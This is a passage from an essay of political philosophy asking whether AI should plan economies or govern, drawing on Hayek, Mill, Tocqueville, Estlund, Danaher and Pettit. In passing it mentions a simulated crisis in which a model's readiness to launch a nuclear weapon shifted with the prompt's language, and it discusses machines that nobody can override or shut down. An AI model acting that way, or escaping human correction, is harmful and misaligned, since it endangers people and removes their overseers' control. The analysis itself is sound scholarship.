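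But records cover only what people have already done. Until somebody tried the thinner plate, every record of stove production would have shown two tonnes per stove. Some preferences also form only when people face a real choice. A shopkeeper may not know what a corner site is worth to her until a rival bids for it, and a survey may not reveal it, because she risks no money by answering. A planner could run experiments and launch new products to learn these things, as companies do, but it would need a way to let many people try ideas it predicted would fail.

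Planners can also gather knowledge in rounds rather than all at once. Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* describes a procedure by the economist Edmond Malinvaud in which the centre proposes prices and each firm replies with the production plan that would be most valuable at those prices. The centre uses the replies to learn more about what each firm can do, improves its plan and proposes new prices. Albert and Hahnel conclude that many of the information and incentive problems that critics emphasise can be solved. AI could make each round much faster, but the procedure still needs honest answers and assumes that firms' abilities do not change during the process.

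A machine planner would therefore probably do best with standard goods, steady demand and familiar technology, and worst with anything new.

### Hayek's argument from freedom

In *The Road to Serfdom*, published a year before his essay on knowledge, Hayek made a different argument against planning, one that depends less on the planner's competence.

One part concerns values, because a single plan needs a single ranking of aims, which *The Road to Serfdom* calls a "comprehensive common code of values". The planner in the steel example had to know how many ploughs a stove was worth. A planner of everything would also need to know how many hospital beds a concert hall, a mosque or a wetland was worth. Free people don't agree on this. They might all vote for a plan and then discover they wanted different ones. Hayek thought that the more the state directs, the less agreement there will be, so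 officials will have to impose a ranking that many people reject.

The other part concerns power, because whoever allocates all the paper and all the buildings can stop a newspaper from printing or a congregation from meeting without banning either. In a condensed version of the book published by FEE (2015), an American free-market foundation, Hayek argues that whoever controls all the means of production "has complete power over us". He admits that private owners can coerce people too, but a worker with a tyrannical employer can look for another one unless the state owns every workplace.

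One objection is that markets also rank people's aims, by how much money they have. A rich man heating his pool can outbid a poor tenant heating a flat. In a town with one large employer, the freedom to look elsewhere may be of little use. These are serious faults, but giving everything to a single owner would not obviously cure them. Lange's scheme is a stronger challenge, because it lets people choose their purchases and jobs. Buyers, not officials, would decide how many ploughs a stove was worth. But the board would still decide how much to invest and which public goods to provide, and the state would own all the printing presses.

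### A planner that solved the knowledge problem

If a machine knew what every person wanted and how to produce it, part of the argument about values would fail. The machine would not have to decide whether films matter more than churches, because it could supply films to some people and churches to others, as a market does.

Conflicts would remain wherever one person's aim rules out another's. If half a town wants to flood a valley for a reservoir and the other half wants to preserve the valley, knowing exactly how strongly each resident feels does not determine how much weight each person's wishes should get. Somebody would have to decide that and write the answer into the machine's objective function. A market doesn't settle the conflict fairly either, but it doesn't require everyone to accept one official answer.

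The argument about power still holds in full. A planner with information about what everyone wanted would also have information about what each person could least bear to lose. Even if it never used that information against anyone, everyone's freedom would depend on its objective function and on whoever could change it. Making the program impossible to change would protect people from a future dictator, but it would also prevent them from changing the plan when they changed their minds.

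### Planning only a few sectors

Samothrakis would have a computer plan basic goods and leave scarce or novel ones to private firms. Most of the objections are weaker against this kind of plan. Its planners could see market prices for steel and labour, as Mises's state enterprises could. People largely agree that everyone needs food and heating, so the plan requires much less agreement about values. Someone who quarrels with the planners could still find a private job and read a private newspaper.

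Hayek thought mixing central direction with competition would work worse than either system alone, and scholars disagree about how far he meant his warning about freedom to apply to mixed economies. Britain is a partial test. After 1945 it nationalised its coal mines, its railways and most of its hospitals, yet it kept holding free elections, and later governments sold the mines and railways. That counts against any claim that limited planning must end in dictatorship, though it doesn't show that the state ran these industries well.

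Which sectors a state plans matters more than how many. A state that planned all shoe production would have little hold over its citizens, but one that controlled electricity or payments could disrupt almost anything they did. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek says that a free country binds its government by rules "fixed and announced beforehand". A grid operator that must supply everyone at published rates has much less control over people than one that decides case by case who gets electricity. A computer may follow a published rule more consistently than an official would. But if a complex model allocates electricity in ways nobody can predict, citizens cannot plan around it, even if no official interferes.

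## Do citizens lose personal autonomy when machines decide public matters?

Citizens probably lose little personal autonomy when a machine takes over decisions they never made, such as setting interest rates. They lose more when it replaces something they did themselves, such as serving on juries or running a town. Hayek feared what a planner could do to people who depended on it. But even if nobody abused the system, people who no longer make public decisions might become worse at directing their own lives.

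### What autonomy requires

Kant argues in his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* that thinking for oneself takes courage as well as intelligence. He writes that people who could use their own understanding find it easier to rely on a book than on their own judgment, and to let a doctor choose their diet. Those who take charge of them exaggerate the danger of thinking for themselves, and eventually most people really can't do it because nobody ever let them try.

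The Prussian writer Wilhelm von Humboldt thought that people should develop all their powers into a balanced whole, which requires freedom and a variety of situations. In *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, written in the early 1790s, he argues that the state should only provide security and not also try to make its citizens happy. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4708* (2024), he warns that a person whom others often lead becomes willing to give up whatever capacity for independent action he has left. He feels that someone else now does the worrying and that following instructions is enough.

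Humboldt's argument applies better to economic planning than to war. He leaves defence to the state, and a machine that directs a country's defence doesn't lead the citizens any more than a general does.

John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that judgement, like a muscle, grows only with use. Someone who chooses a plan of life has to observe, predict, weigh the options and then keep to the decision, whereas copying custom takes only the ability to imitate. Mill grants that other people might guide someone who does none of this along a good path, but he asks what that person would be worth as a human being.

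Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), puts more weight on circumstances. He holds that autonomous people partly shape their own lives. To do so, they need the mental abilities to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a man trapped in a pit for the rest of his life. The man has enough food and can decide when to eat and sleep, but none of his choices matters much. Raz also imagines a woman on a small island who is constantly hunted by a fierce animal. She uses her judgement all day but still isn't autonomous, because she can think only about survival.

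These accounts lead to different verdicts on a machine that chooses well. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests that AI could steer people towards better cars, insurance or medical treatment while leaving them free to refuse. He reads Mill as defending free choice because people know their own circumstances best, so the defence weakens if AI knows those circumstances better. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein, emphasises Mill's other reason, that people get better at choosing by doing it. They don't get that benefit when a machine chooses for them, however accurate it is.

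### Mill's good despot

In Mill's time, people often said that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if the monarch were good. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill accepts for the sake of argument that such a monarch would pass good laws, pick the best officials and keep taxes light and fair. He notes that this concedes a lot, because the monarch would need accurate reports on every branch of government in every district and would have only 24 hours a day to deal with them. A computer might overcome this limit, which makes the thought experiment more relevant now than in 1861.

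Mill then argues that most subjects would stop thinking about public affairs, because their thoughts could have no effect. A few scholars and civil servants would stay well informed, and everyone would still need some practical sense to run a household or a business. But the public would understand politics only as well as people who have never held a tool understand carpentry. With nothing to do for their country, they would also stop caring about it, and would put up with bad policies as if they were natural events.

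He concludes that in an advanced country, a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because a bad despot at least leaves people with the spirit to resist. His example is Rome, where he thinks nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus left people too weak to rebel against Tiberius.

A good despot might try to prevent this by allowing a free press and elected councils. Mill replies that public opinion would then sometimes turn against him. If he gave way, he would no longer be a despot. If he refused, he would have to suppress the opposition or live in permanent conflict with it.

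The designers of a governing machine would face the same choice. If the machine changed its decisions whenever most people objected, the public would really be deciding. If it never did, people would soon learn that objecting achieved nothing. The designers could make it respond to good arguments rather than to the number of people objecting. That would give people some reason to think, but the machine would still judge which arguments were good.

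Mill's reasoning about incentives is stronger than his history. Romans had other reasons not to rebel against Tiberius, such as his command of the army. Mill also relies on a stereotype of "Oriental" peoples as stagnant, and he defended despotism over peoples he considered uncivilised as long as it improved them.

### Small decisions and great ones

Two decades earlier, Tocqueville's *Democracy in America* described a similar ruler. Below it is a crowd of equal, isolated people, each absorbed in family and small pleasures. Its power is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It keeps them safe, directs their industry and divides up their inheritances. It seldom forces anyone to act, but it covers society with small, complicated rules until people lose the will to do anything for themselves. People may even elect such a government, and then console themselves that they chose their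 own guardians.

Tocqueville thinks control over the details of daily life does the most damage to character. People must obey orders on important matters only occasionally, whereas petty rules frustrate everyone every day. He would consider freedom less necessary in great things than in little ones, if people could be sure of keeping one without the other.

By this reasoning, a machine that decided how to respond to a naval blockade would do less harm to citizens' characters than one that ran their schools, parks and building permits. Far more people could die as a result of the blockade decision, but most citizens never had a part in such decisions. But Tocqueville's condition matters, because a government that makes all the great decisions unchecked can abolish the small freedoms whenever it likes.

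### The argument from practice

Mill and Tocqueville together supply an argument against delegation that doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes:

1. People can direct their own lives only if they practise using their judgement.
2. Public affairs are an important place to practise.
3. Delegating public decisions to machines takes that practice away.
4. Delegation therefore reduces personal autonomy.

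The argument also assumes that people wouldn't get enough practice elsewhere. Recent research on AI and skill bears mainly on the first step.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. It compares 795 examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 that the doctors did without AI in the three months afterwards. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (a drop of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5).

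This suggests that even experts can lose some of their skill within months. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

Cosmos Institute cites a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams they took without it. It also cites Fernandes and colleagues, who found that people who knew more about AI were worse at judging their own performance when they used it. If that holds more widely, people might not notice their skills declining.

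These results carry over to politics only in part. Researchers can score adenoma detection and exam questions against right answers, but they have no comparable way to score choices between conflicting aims, which are part of political judgement. The doctors had also spent years doing the task themselves, whereas most citizens have never estimated how inflation will respond to a higher interest rate and so have no such skill to lose. The Polish study is more relevant to officials, such as an intelligence analyst who stops reading the original reports or a central bank economist who stops making forecasts.

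People can also lose a skill without losing autonomy. Most people can't navigate by the stars, but they direct their own lives as much as those who can. Mill's argument holds only if people's general ability to weigh reasons and act on them declines, and neither the Polish study nor the student experiment measured that ability.

### What people learn from public affairs

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill argues that most people learn very little from their work, a routine that serves their daily wants and never turns their minds to anything beyond themselves and their families. He thinks public duties widen their concerns, because a juror or parish officer has to weigh other people's interests and apply general principles. He credits the popular courts and assembly of ancient Athens with raising the average citizen's intellect above that of any other people.

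Mill's evidence from Athens is mostly the quality of the speeches that orators made there, but researchers have since tested part of his claim about juries. Gastil, Deess and Weiser (2002), in *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room*, compared jurors in one county in Washington State. Those whose criminal trials reached a verdict were more likely to vote in later elections than those who deadlocked, served as alternates or went home during the trial, even after allowing for how often they had voted before. This supports Mill's view that public duties make people care about public affairs. It doesn't show that such duties improve people's judgement, let alone how people run their own lives.

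Many people now also get plenty of practice in weighing other people's interests through their jobs, and more in their families and clubs. A nurse does it when deciding which of three patients to see first, and a manager does it when drawing up a holiday rota. Under dictatorships, people with no say in government have still raised children, run businesses and chosen their own friends and beliefs, sometimes at great risk.

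When machines decide public matters, citizens lose practice in making decisions jointly with strangers. A nurse can rely on her profession's rules about whom to treat first, but residents who must close one of their town's three schools have to agree on what matters, persuade people they dislike, and live with the result if they lose. These skills of self-government may help little with choosing a career or leaving a bad marriage. The argument from practice is therefore more convincing about collective self-government than about personal autonomy.

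### How much practice delegation removes

Delegating a decision to a machine takes away practice in deciding only from the people who used to take part. Twelve people vote on American interest rates, so replacing them with a machine would take practice from them and their staff. If a country holds 10,000 jury trials a year with 12 jurors each, replacing the juries would take practice from up to 120,000 people a year. Citizens would also lose more practice if treaties were delegated in Switzerland, where voters narrowly rejected membership of the European Economic Area in 1992, than in a country where ministers decide on treaties.

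Kant would add that people can think for themselves about decisions they don't make. A soldier on duty must obey orders and a citizen must pay taxes, but both should be free to publish their criticisms. He suggests that limits on civil freedom can help freedom of thought grow. If he is right, citizens could still think for themselves if a machine governed, as long as they could argue about its decisions in public. An opaque system would make that harder, since critics could challenge its results but not its reasoning.

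Mill disagrees, because he thinks only a few people in each generation will think hard about a question when their answer can't affect anything. This is too pessimistic, since football fans analyse team selections in great detail without any power over them. But fans can also demand an expensive new striker without having to balance the club's budget, and citizens who never face political trade-offs can be just as careless in their opinions.

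### How delegation could increase autonomy

A good decision can widen people's options whether a person or a machine makes it. Suppose a machine sets interest rates so well that it prevents a recession in which a million people would have lost their jobs. Because they keep their jobs, many of them can afford to move, study or leave an employer who mistreats them. On Raz's account they have gained autonomy, even though none of them made any judgement about monetary policy. Preventing a war could do even more for autonomy, because conscripted soldiers have very few choices and may be killed.

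Mill argues that good government without the people's participation won't last, just as freedom seldom lasts when a foreign army wins it for a people who took no part. That may be true of a whole system of government, but it is hardly a reason to reject one well-run service.

Raz's condition of independence sets a firmer limit, because more options don't make people autonomous if the machine also manipulates what they want. Cosmos Institute describes how this could happen without any ill intent. A system that steers people towards what they would choose without bias needs a definition of bias, and people who follow its advice for years may adopt its standards. They would then approve of its decisions partly because it had shaped their standards.

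A government can often benefit from a machine's predictions without letting the machine decide. In *On Liberty*, Mill describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If officials know that the bridge is unsafe and have no time to warn him, they may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is only some risk, they should warn him and let him decide whether to cross. Most machine predictions are uncertain warnings like this. The example doesn't fully apply to public decisions, though, because the man risks only his own life, while a government that goes to war endangers everyone in the country, including people who opposed the war.

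### Choosing to let a machine decide

People might also prefer to delegate these decisions. A violinist who would rather practise than study monetary policy is using her own judgement about how to spend her life, and requiring her to attend meetings about inflation would hardly make her more autonomous.

Kant allows people to postpone their own enlightenment for a while, but he denies that they may renounce it permanently, especially on behalf of later generations, and he considers any contract to do so void. He was writing about churches that bind their members to fixed doctrines, but the same reasoning applies to a vote to hand decisions to a machine permanently and beyond question. The violinist can start reading about inflation next year if she changes her mind, whereas a permanent transfer of power would bind her, her grandchildren and everyone who voted against it. Whether a majority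 may impose even a temporary transfer is a question of legitimacy rather than personal autonomy.

### The judgement that supervisors need

Even if delegation left people's private lives unharmed, a loss of political judgement would matter, because somebody has to notice when the machine goes wrong. Tocqueville doubted that people who had given up governing themselves could choose good governors. Mill likewise warns in *Considerations on Representative Government* that an extremely passive people would elect its own tyrants. Officials may also lose the ability to spot a bad recommendation after years of accepting good ones.

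People can supervise experts whose work they couldn't do themselves, as when a patient compares heart surgeons' survival rates. There is no such record for wars, so anyone supervising a machine's advice about a war has to judge its reasoning before the results are known. That takes skill that people can lose when they delegate. Officials could keep some of that skill by writing down their own estimates before they see the machine's, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand.

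### Koralus's philosophy tutor

The philosopher Philipp Koralus wants AI to help people exercise their own judgement instead of replacing it. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (2025), he argues that modern life involves so many complicated choices that people without AI may be unable to act effectively. But if AI frames those choices for them, they may end up with "autocomplete for life", in which their priorities come from somewhere else.

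Koralus mainly criticises nudges, which influence a choice without removing any option. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan automatically but let them opt out. AI could give each person a different nudge for every decision. Koralus objects that citizens would then have no shared experience of the policy to criticise. They would also learn less from trying things themselves, because the system would filter their choices through its own model of how the world works.

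He proposes an AI system that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students consider the important questions but doesn't try to convert them to a particular answer. For example, the tutor might ask whether someone who looks at a broken watch showing noon, when it happens to be noon, knows what time it is. Most people say no, and many then give up the idea that a justified true belief always counts as knowledge. The tutor asked the question, but they changed their minds for reasons they accept.

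Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering any appropriate further question. A hungry person in a hurry might order fish and vegetables, and would make the same choice after thinking about health and delivery times. A banner showing the most popular dish could make them order that instead, out of a fear of missing out that they would reject on reflection. That choice isn't really their own, even though the banner removes no options.

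In public affairs, the tutor would support decisions. An analyst who asked about a suspicious ship might get questions about what else the cargo could be and who had checked the manifest, instead of a finished intelligence report. Residents deciding which school to close might have to consider how children whose families have no car would get to the remaining schools.

There is some evidence that this kind of design protects learning. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, another group of students used a version of the chatbot that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of simply giving answers. This largely removed the harm to their exam results, though they didn't do clearly better than students without AI. Koralus cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which conversations with AI lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. That is weaker support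 for his method, since the researchers had told the chatbot to persuade people.

An AI tutor steers voters by choosing which questions to ask them. Before a referendum on joining a military alliance, a tutor could ask whether voters would send soldiers to die for a distant country, or what would happen if an enemy attacked their own country while it had no allies. Both questions are reasonable, but hearing only one may change a voter's conclusion. Koralus admits that questions can manipulate, and that a tutor's own views guide which ones a student explores. He replies that the tutor must seek the truth, and that people should own their AI systems, keep their conversations private and be able to choose between competing products. Competition would limit any one company's influence, but many people might choose a tutor whose questions never made them uncomfortable.

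The tutor would also share a fault that Koralus finds in personalised nudges. If a million voters each had a private conversation before the referendum, nobody could tell whether the questions as a whole had favoured one side. An electoral commission could publish a standard list of questions for every tutor to use, but it would have to decide which questions matter most, and in many referendums that is what the two sides disagree about.

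## Would better decisions give a machine the right to rule?

Most political philosophers think that deciding well does not by itself give anyone the right to rule, and the same would be true of a machine. But some of their reasons are weaker against machines than against people. Suppose a machine governed a country superbly, and its citizens kept the powers of judgement that Mill feared they would lose under a good despot. Someone who had to pay its taxes or fight in its wars could still ask why they should obey it.

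### The argument from results

The argument for letting such a machine rule is that governments exist to keep people safe, prosperous and fairly treated, so power should go to whoever does this best. On this view, if a machine would start fewer needless wars and cause fewer recessions than a cabinet of politicians, it should replace them.

Instrumentalists hold that a government's right to rule depends only on its results. Pure proceduralists think it depends on how the government reaches its decisions, for example on whether the people affected can understand and influence them. The legal philosopher John Danaher rejects both pure views in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Someone who cared only about accurate verdicts could justify treating a witness cruelly to get better evidence, while a pure proceduralist could justify a respectful hearing that clearly led to a terrible decision. Danaher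 therefore considers both results and procedure, so a machine's good results would support its right to rule but would not be enough to establish it.

Joseph Raz has a subtler theory of authority that is also based on results. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises it as the view that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. Drivers, for instance, want to avoid collisions, and they do better by obeying traffic signals than by guessing what everyone else will do. They don't need to understand how the signals work, but they need some way to check that obeying them helps.

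### Dahl and the control of nuclear weapons

The American political scientist Robert Dahl used the word guardianship for rule by those thought specially qualified to know the public good. Plato's philosopher-kings are the classic example. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Dahl treated nuclear strategy as the strongest case for guardianship. Few voters know much about warheads or an enemy's command system, governments keep much of the information secret, and a mistake could kill millions.

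Dahl argued that choices about nuclear weapons combine technical knowledge with moral judgement, and that technical experts have no special standing on the moral part. An engineer can estimate how many people a strike on a missile base would kill. A government cannot determine from that estimate how many foreign civilians it may kill to protect its own, or whether it should risk one of its cities to defend an ally. Technical details such as a list of targets or the cut-off in a bail formula also contain moral choices, so leaving the values to voters and the details to experts would not solve the problem.

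A defender of machine rule could reply that a machine might become an expert in ethics as well as in weapons. Nothing rules this out in principle, but current models show little sign of such expertise. In one of the simulated crises described earlier, a model's willingness to launch a nuclear weapon depended on whether the prompt was in English or Japanese, though the language has no bearing on whether a launch is right.

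Still, Dahl's argument depends partly on human limitations. Rost notes that Dahl thought no group of people had shown the knowledge and virtue that guardians would need. A far more capable machine might have that knowledge, and the case against guardianship would then have to rely on its other arguments.

### Estlund's question to the experts

The American philosopher David Estlund offers an argument that would still apply if the guardians did know best. He considers the following case for epistocracy, or rule by those who know more:

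1. Some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions these are.
3. People who know better should therefore have power over the rest.

Many democrats have attacked the first two steps. According to *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, some say that political answers are only personal preferences, and others that knowledge of the right answers is evenly spread. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts both steps and rejects the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. An expert may be right, but "what makes you boss?" Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, illustrates the fallacy well in a passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. A nutritionist may know exactly what someone should eat, but that gives her no right to make them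 eat it.

Patients choose their nutritionists, but most people never agreed to the government that rules them, so Estlund thinks that political power needs a justification every reasonable citizen could accept. This requirement is hard for experts to meet. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he considers giving more political power to college graduates or economists. Given how such schemes have worked in the past, a citizen could reasonably suspect that the privileged group's faults would cancel out the benefits of its education. Estlund doesn't claim that this suspicion is correct, only that it is reasonable and that this is enough to defeat the group's claim to rule.

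A machine would be in a stronger position than the economists if its record were so good that nobody could reasonably doubt it. No reasonable person objects that a pocket calculator might be biased against the poor. But a decision to go to war is harder to check than a calculator's answers.

Estlund's own position faces a difficulty too, because majority rule is also open to reasonable doubt. His best reply is that majority rule gives everyone a vote, so no one has to accept that some citizens are better judges than others.

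### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher extends the argument to what he calls algocracy, a system in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people take part in public decisions. Such a system can exist without robots seizing power or replacing the whole government. Following Lippert-Rasmussen, he points out that people can favour a decision-maker for its superior knowledge in a single field or for a short time. A country that let a machine set only its interest rates, because the machine knew more, would be doing this on a small scale.

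Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy, because legitimate procedures must let people take part in public decisions and understand them, and this reliance makes both harder. His example is Amazon's warehouses. Human stockkeepers shelve books together alphabetically, but Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space, so very different products end up side by side. The system wastes less and fills orders faster, and the staff understand its purpose, but nobody can find anything without the software. Danaher thinks public institutions could develop in the same way, with each new system looking like an improvement until nobody can follow how the state reaches its decisions.

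Danaher argues that citizens should be able to examine and criticise the factors that lead the state to investigate them, though they need not understand every line of code. He rejects the objection that they need to know only what a system is for, such as picking out likely tax evaders, because that would not treat them as equals.

He sees three obstacles to giving them that ability. Companies and governments keep many systems secret. Programs that learn their own rules from data often can't produce reasons that a person can follow. And a new algorithm usually has to work with many others, so understanding one may explain little about the final decision.

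*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* replies that critics may overestimate the problem, because many systems use simple methods such as decision trees, and researchers are developing ways to explain the outputs of complex ones. This reply works well for simple formulas such as the Taylor rule, but less well for a large language model, whose written explanation may not match what caused its answer.

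### Why Danaher doubts both remedies

Danaher thinks blocking or dismantling algorithmic systems would be difficult because the technology is already everywhere. He also thinks it would often be wrong to do so, because the benefits are real. An understaffed tax agency can use an algorithm to find evasion that would otherwise deprive schools and hospitals of money. Algorithms may also treat people more fairly than officials do. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky suggests that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudice. Danaher is more cautious, because programmers can build the same prejudice into the code, but he thinks careful design could reduce it.

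He also considers ways to keep the algorithms while helping people understand them. Having officials review the results might only replace rule by machines with rule by the few specialists able to review them. Even with drugs or implants that improved their thinking, people still couldn't follow a calculation with billions of parts. Citizens could record what officials do, just as officials record citizens, but the recordings wouldn't explain how an algorithm works.

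Danaher's last suggestion is to give every citizen a personal AI that interprets the government's AI. Most citizens would have to rely on someone else to build it, and might defer to it. He cites evidence from chess teams made up of people and computers, where top players could be a disadvantage because they overruled the computer too often. A citizen with a very good assistant might likewise learn to stop overruling it.

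His pessimism is more justified for taxation and welfare, where governments already depend on such systems, than for the decision to start a war. Governments could refuse to delegate that decision without dismantling anything, and they would give up only a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated.

### Does opacity matter in itself?

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Mikhail Volkov (2025) argues against Danaher that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate the public's rights or its own obligations to the public. Volkov also argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense. If so, the standards people apply to human rulers have less force against algorithms, and critics of algocracy need a different argument.

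The first part of this argument is persuasive. If a city times its traffic lights with a program that nobody understands, and traffic flows well, few people have a complaint. But if the city uses an equally opaque program to cut off someone's disability benefit, it denies her the chance she was owed to show that the program made a mistake.

The second part is weaker, because it overlooks the people who chose the program. A city that owes a claimant a fair hearing still owes it after handing her case to a program, which has no duties of its own. Otherwise any government could escape its duties by buying software. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) support this view in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, arguing that decision-makers owe consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system can violate this duty.

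Volkov's point is stronger when no person is left in charge. Suppose an earlier generation had installed a machine that nobody alive could change or switch off. If the machine had no duties, its subjects could not accuse it of neglecting them, and the people who installed it would be dead. But this hardly makes the machine legitimate. Its subjects would have nobody to complain to, which many people would consider worse than living under a ruler who ignored complaints.

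### An equal say

If opacity is not the basic problem, there are other reasons to deny that good results are enough to give a machine the right to rule. In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff calls the view that experts' superior knowledge justifies their political authority "the epistocratic claim." He and Thomas Christiano are among the philosophers who connect democratic authority with equality. If the votes of 100 economists outweighed those of a million other people, economic policy might improve, but everyone else would have an inferior status in their own country. According to Rost, Christiano adds that people must be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals.

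This objection is more effective against economists than against machines. Theodore Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* imagines an ideal "algocrat" that has read everything ever digitised, can correct for the biases in it, and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. Unlike a dictator, it would not live among its subjects or collect privileges. Nobody would have to defer to a neighbour who had more votes, because everyone would be equally without power.

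But real machines have owners. If a dozen engineers could edit a governing machine's objective function, they would have far more power than other citizens, even if they lived modestly. The objection would then apply to them as it does to any small ruling group. It would stop applying only if nobody could control the machine, which would make the problem of domination worse.

### The benign master

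The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. A slave with a kind master may go years without a beating or an unwelcome order, but he is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. On this view, a ruler is legitimate only if the people share control over its power and can contest how it uses that power. A good record can't substitute for this, because it shows only how the ruler has acted so far.

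In *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe Pettit's "tough luck" test, under which people should be able to regard a law that goes against them as bad luck rather than as a sign that someone else's will controls them. A farmer who loses a vote on water rights can see it as bad luck if he had the same influence as everyone else and might win next time. He could not see it that way if a machine cut off his water and no vote could change its decision.

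Pettit's objection applies to any unaccountable ruler, whether a benevolent king or a benevolent computer, but it doesn't apply to every machine. The formula that raises American pensions with prices leaves no room for personal dislike, and Congress can repeal it. A pensioner under that formula may be less exposed to other people's whims than one who has to ask an official for an increase each year.

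But machines could make domination worse by replacing the people who might refuse to carry out an order. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on resistance from inside the government, where officials with different views and incentives fight over decisions. The framers of the American constitution assumed this resistance would always exist. A president who wants to use the tax agency against his enemies needs many people to cooperate, and some may resign or talk to a journalist. If software did their work, he might need only the person with access to it.

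Programmers could write software that refuses unlawful orders, and it might refuse more reliably than a frightened official. But one change to the code could remove that protection everywhere at once, whereas a president has to replace or intimidate stubborn officials one at a time.

### Reasons that citizens can assess

The third ground comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. As Rubel and colleagues explain, Rawls thought that political power is justified when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably endorse. People of different faiths and philosophies must be able to share the reasons for those essentials. Seth Lazar goes further and argues that, with rare exceptions, the powerful act legitimately only if they can adequately explain their decisions to those on whose behalf they act.

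Human rulers often fail this test. A government that goes to war on the basis of secret intelligence asks the public to trust it, and a judge who relies on intuition may not know what decided the case. The requirement is therefore an objection to secrecy and arbitrary power in general. But machines may be less able to meet it than human experts. In a chapter summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bertsou and colleagues find that both AI and human experts promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but that AI can make those decisions harder to understand and question.

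Rawls's version would allow some delegation to a machine, because it applies to the essentials of a constitution and not to every decision made under it. Citizens might all understand and endorse a law that let a machine set interest rates within limits, even if none of them could understand why it raised rates on a particular occasion. Lazar's version would allow less, because somebody would still have to explain the increase to the people who lost their jobs as a result.

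Rost separates opacity from incomprehensibility, which call for different responses. A system is opaque when people lack the tools to see how it works, and better tools may fix that. It is incomprehensible when people could see every step and still not follow the reasoning. Eric Loomis's risk score was only opaque, and a law could have required the developer to publish the formula. Legislation can't make people understand reasoning beyond them, so incomprehensibility, if it occurs, is the objection that applies most specifically to machines.

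### Would people want a perfect politician?

Many people say they would welcome some form of machine government. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by researchers at his own institution, IE University in Spain, which asked people about replacing at least some politicians with AI.

| Respondents | Support for replacing some politicians with AI |
|---|---|
| China | More than 75% |
| Europe | 51% |
| United States | 40% |
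| United Kingdom | 31% |

The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so respondents may have had a very different technology in mind. Some may also have been expressing contempt for their politicians. Even an accurate and recent figure would not settle whether a machine had the right to rule, because people can accept a ruler without good reason, as many have accepted charismatic tyrants. Rubel and colleagues distinguish the sociologist's question of whether people accept a ruler from the philosopher's question of whether they have good reason to.

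Lechterman also describes proposals in which citizens' preferences would still determine decisions. The physicist César Hidalgo suggests giving everyone a personal bot trained on their views, which would negotiate laws with everyone else's bots. The writer Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy" that uses people's travel, purchases and online activity to infer what they want. Either system could draw on far more information than a vote every few years provides.

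What people click on late at night may be a poor guide to what they value. Some preferences are cruel or mistaken, and people often discover this only by arguing with others. A system that counted preferences without debate would give the cruel ones the same weight as the rest.

The algocrat would avoid this problem because it could ignore bad preferences. Lechterman argues that instrumentalists, who support democracy for its results, have no principled objection to rule by an algocrat. They can point out that current AI is biased and easy to hack, but if engineers solved those problems, instrumentalists would have to regard handing over power as a moral obligation. He thinks a better objection is that people want to see their society as their own work. Under an algocrat, they might live well and still feel alienated. Lechterman admits that nobody knows how much weight this objection deserves,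 and that many people might accept some alienation in exchange for much less injustice.

That seems right whether or not people's lives are already comfortable. A family facing eviction may care very little whether the policy that saves their home expresses the will of the people. Alienation is a real harm, but on its own it looks too weak to justify large and certain losses to others.

### Authority between very unequal minds

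Rost considers a machine far more capable than any human institution, and assumes everything in its favor except unlimited power. The machine tries to do its job, and its authority covers one field, such as checking compliance with treaties. People can override it or shut it down, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. Rost then applies six tests, which cover legitimacy, accountability, correction, domination, limits on scope and what happens if the system fails.

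The machine fails four of them for structural reasons. Better design might fix two of these failures. Several machines could check one another, so a single fault would not bring down the whole system, and courts could enforce limits on the machine's mandate. But Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination require new theory, because existing theories assume that rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds.

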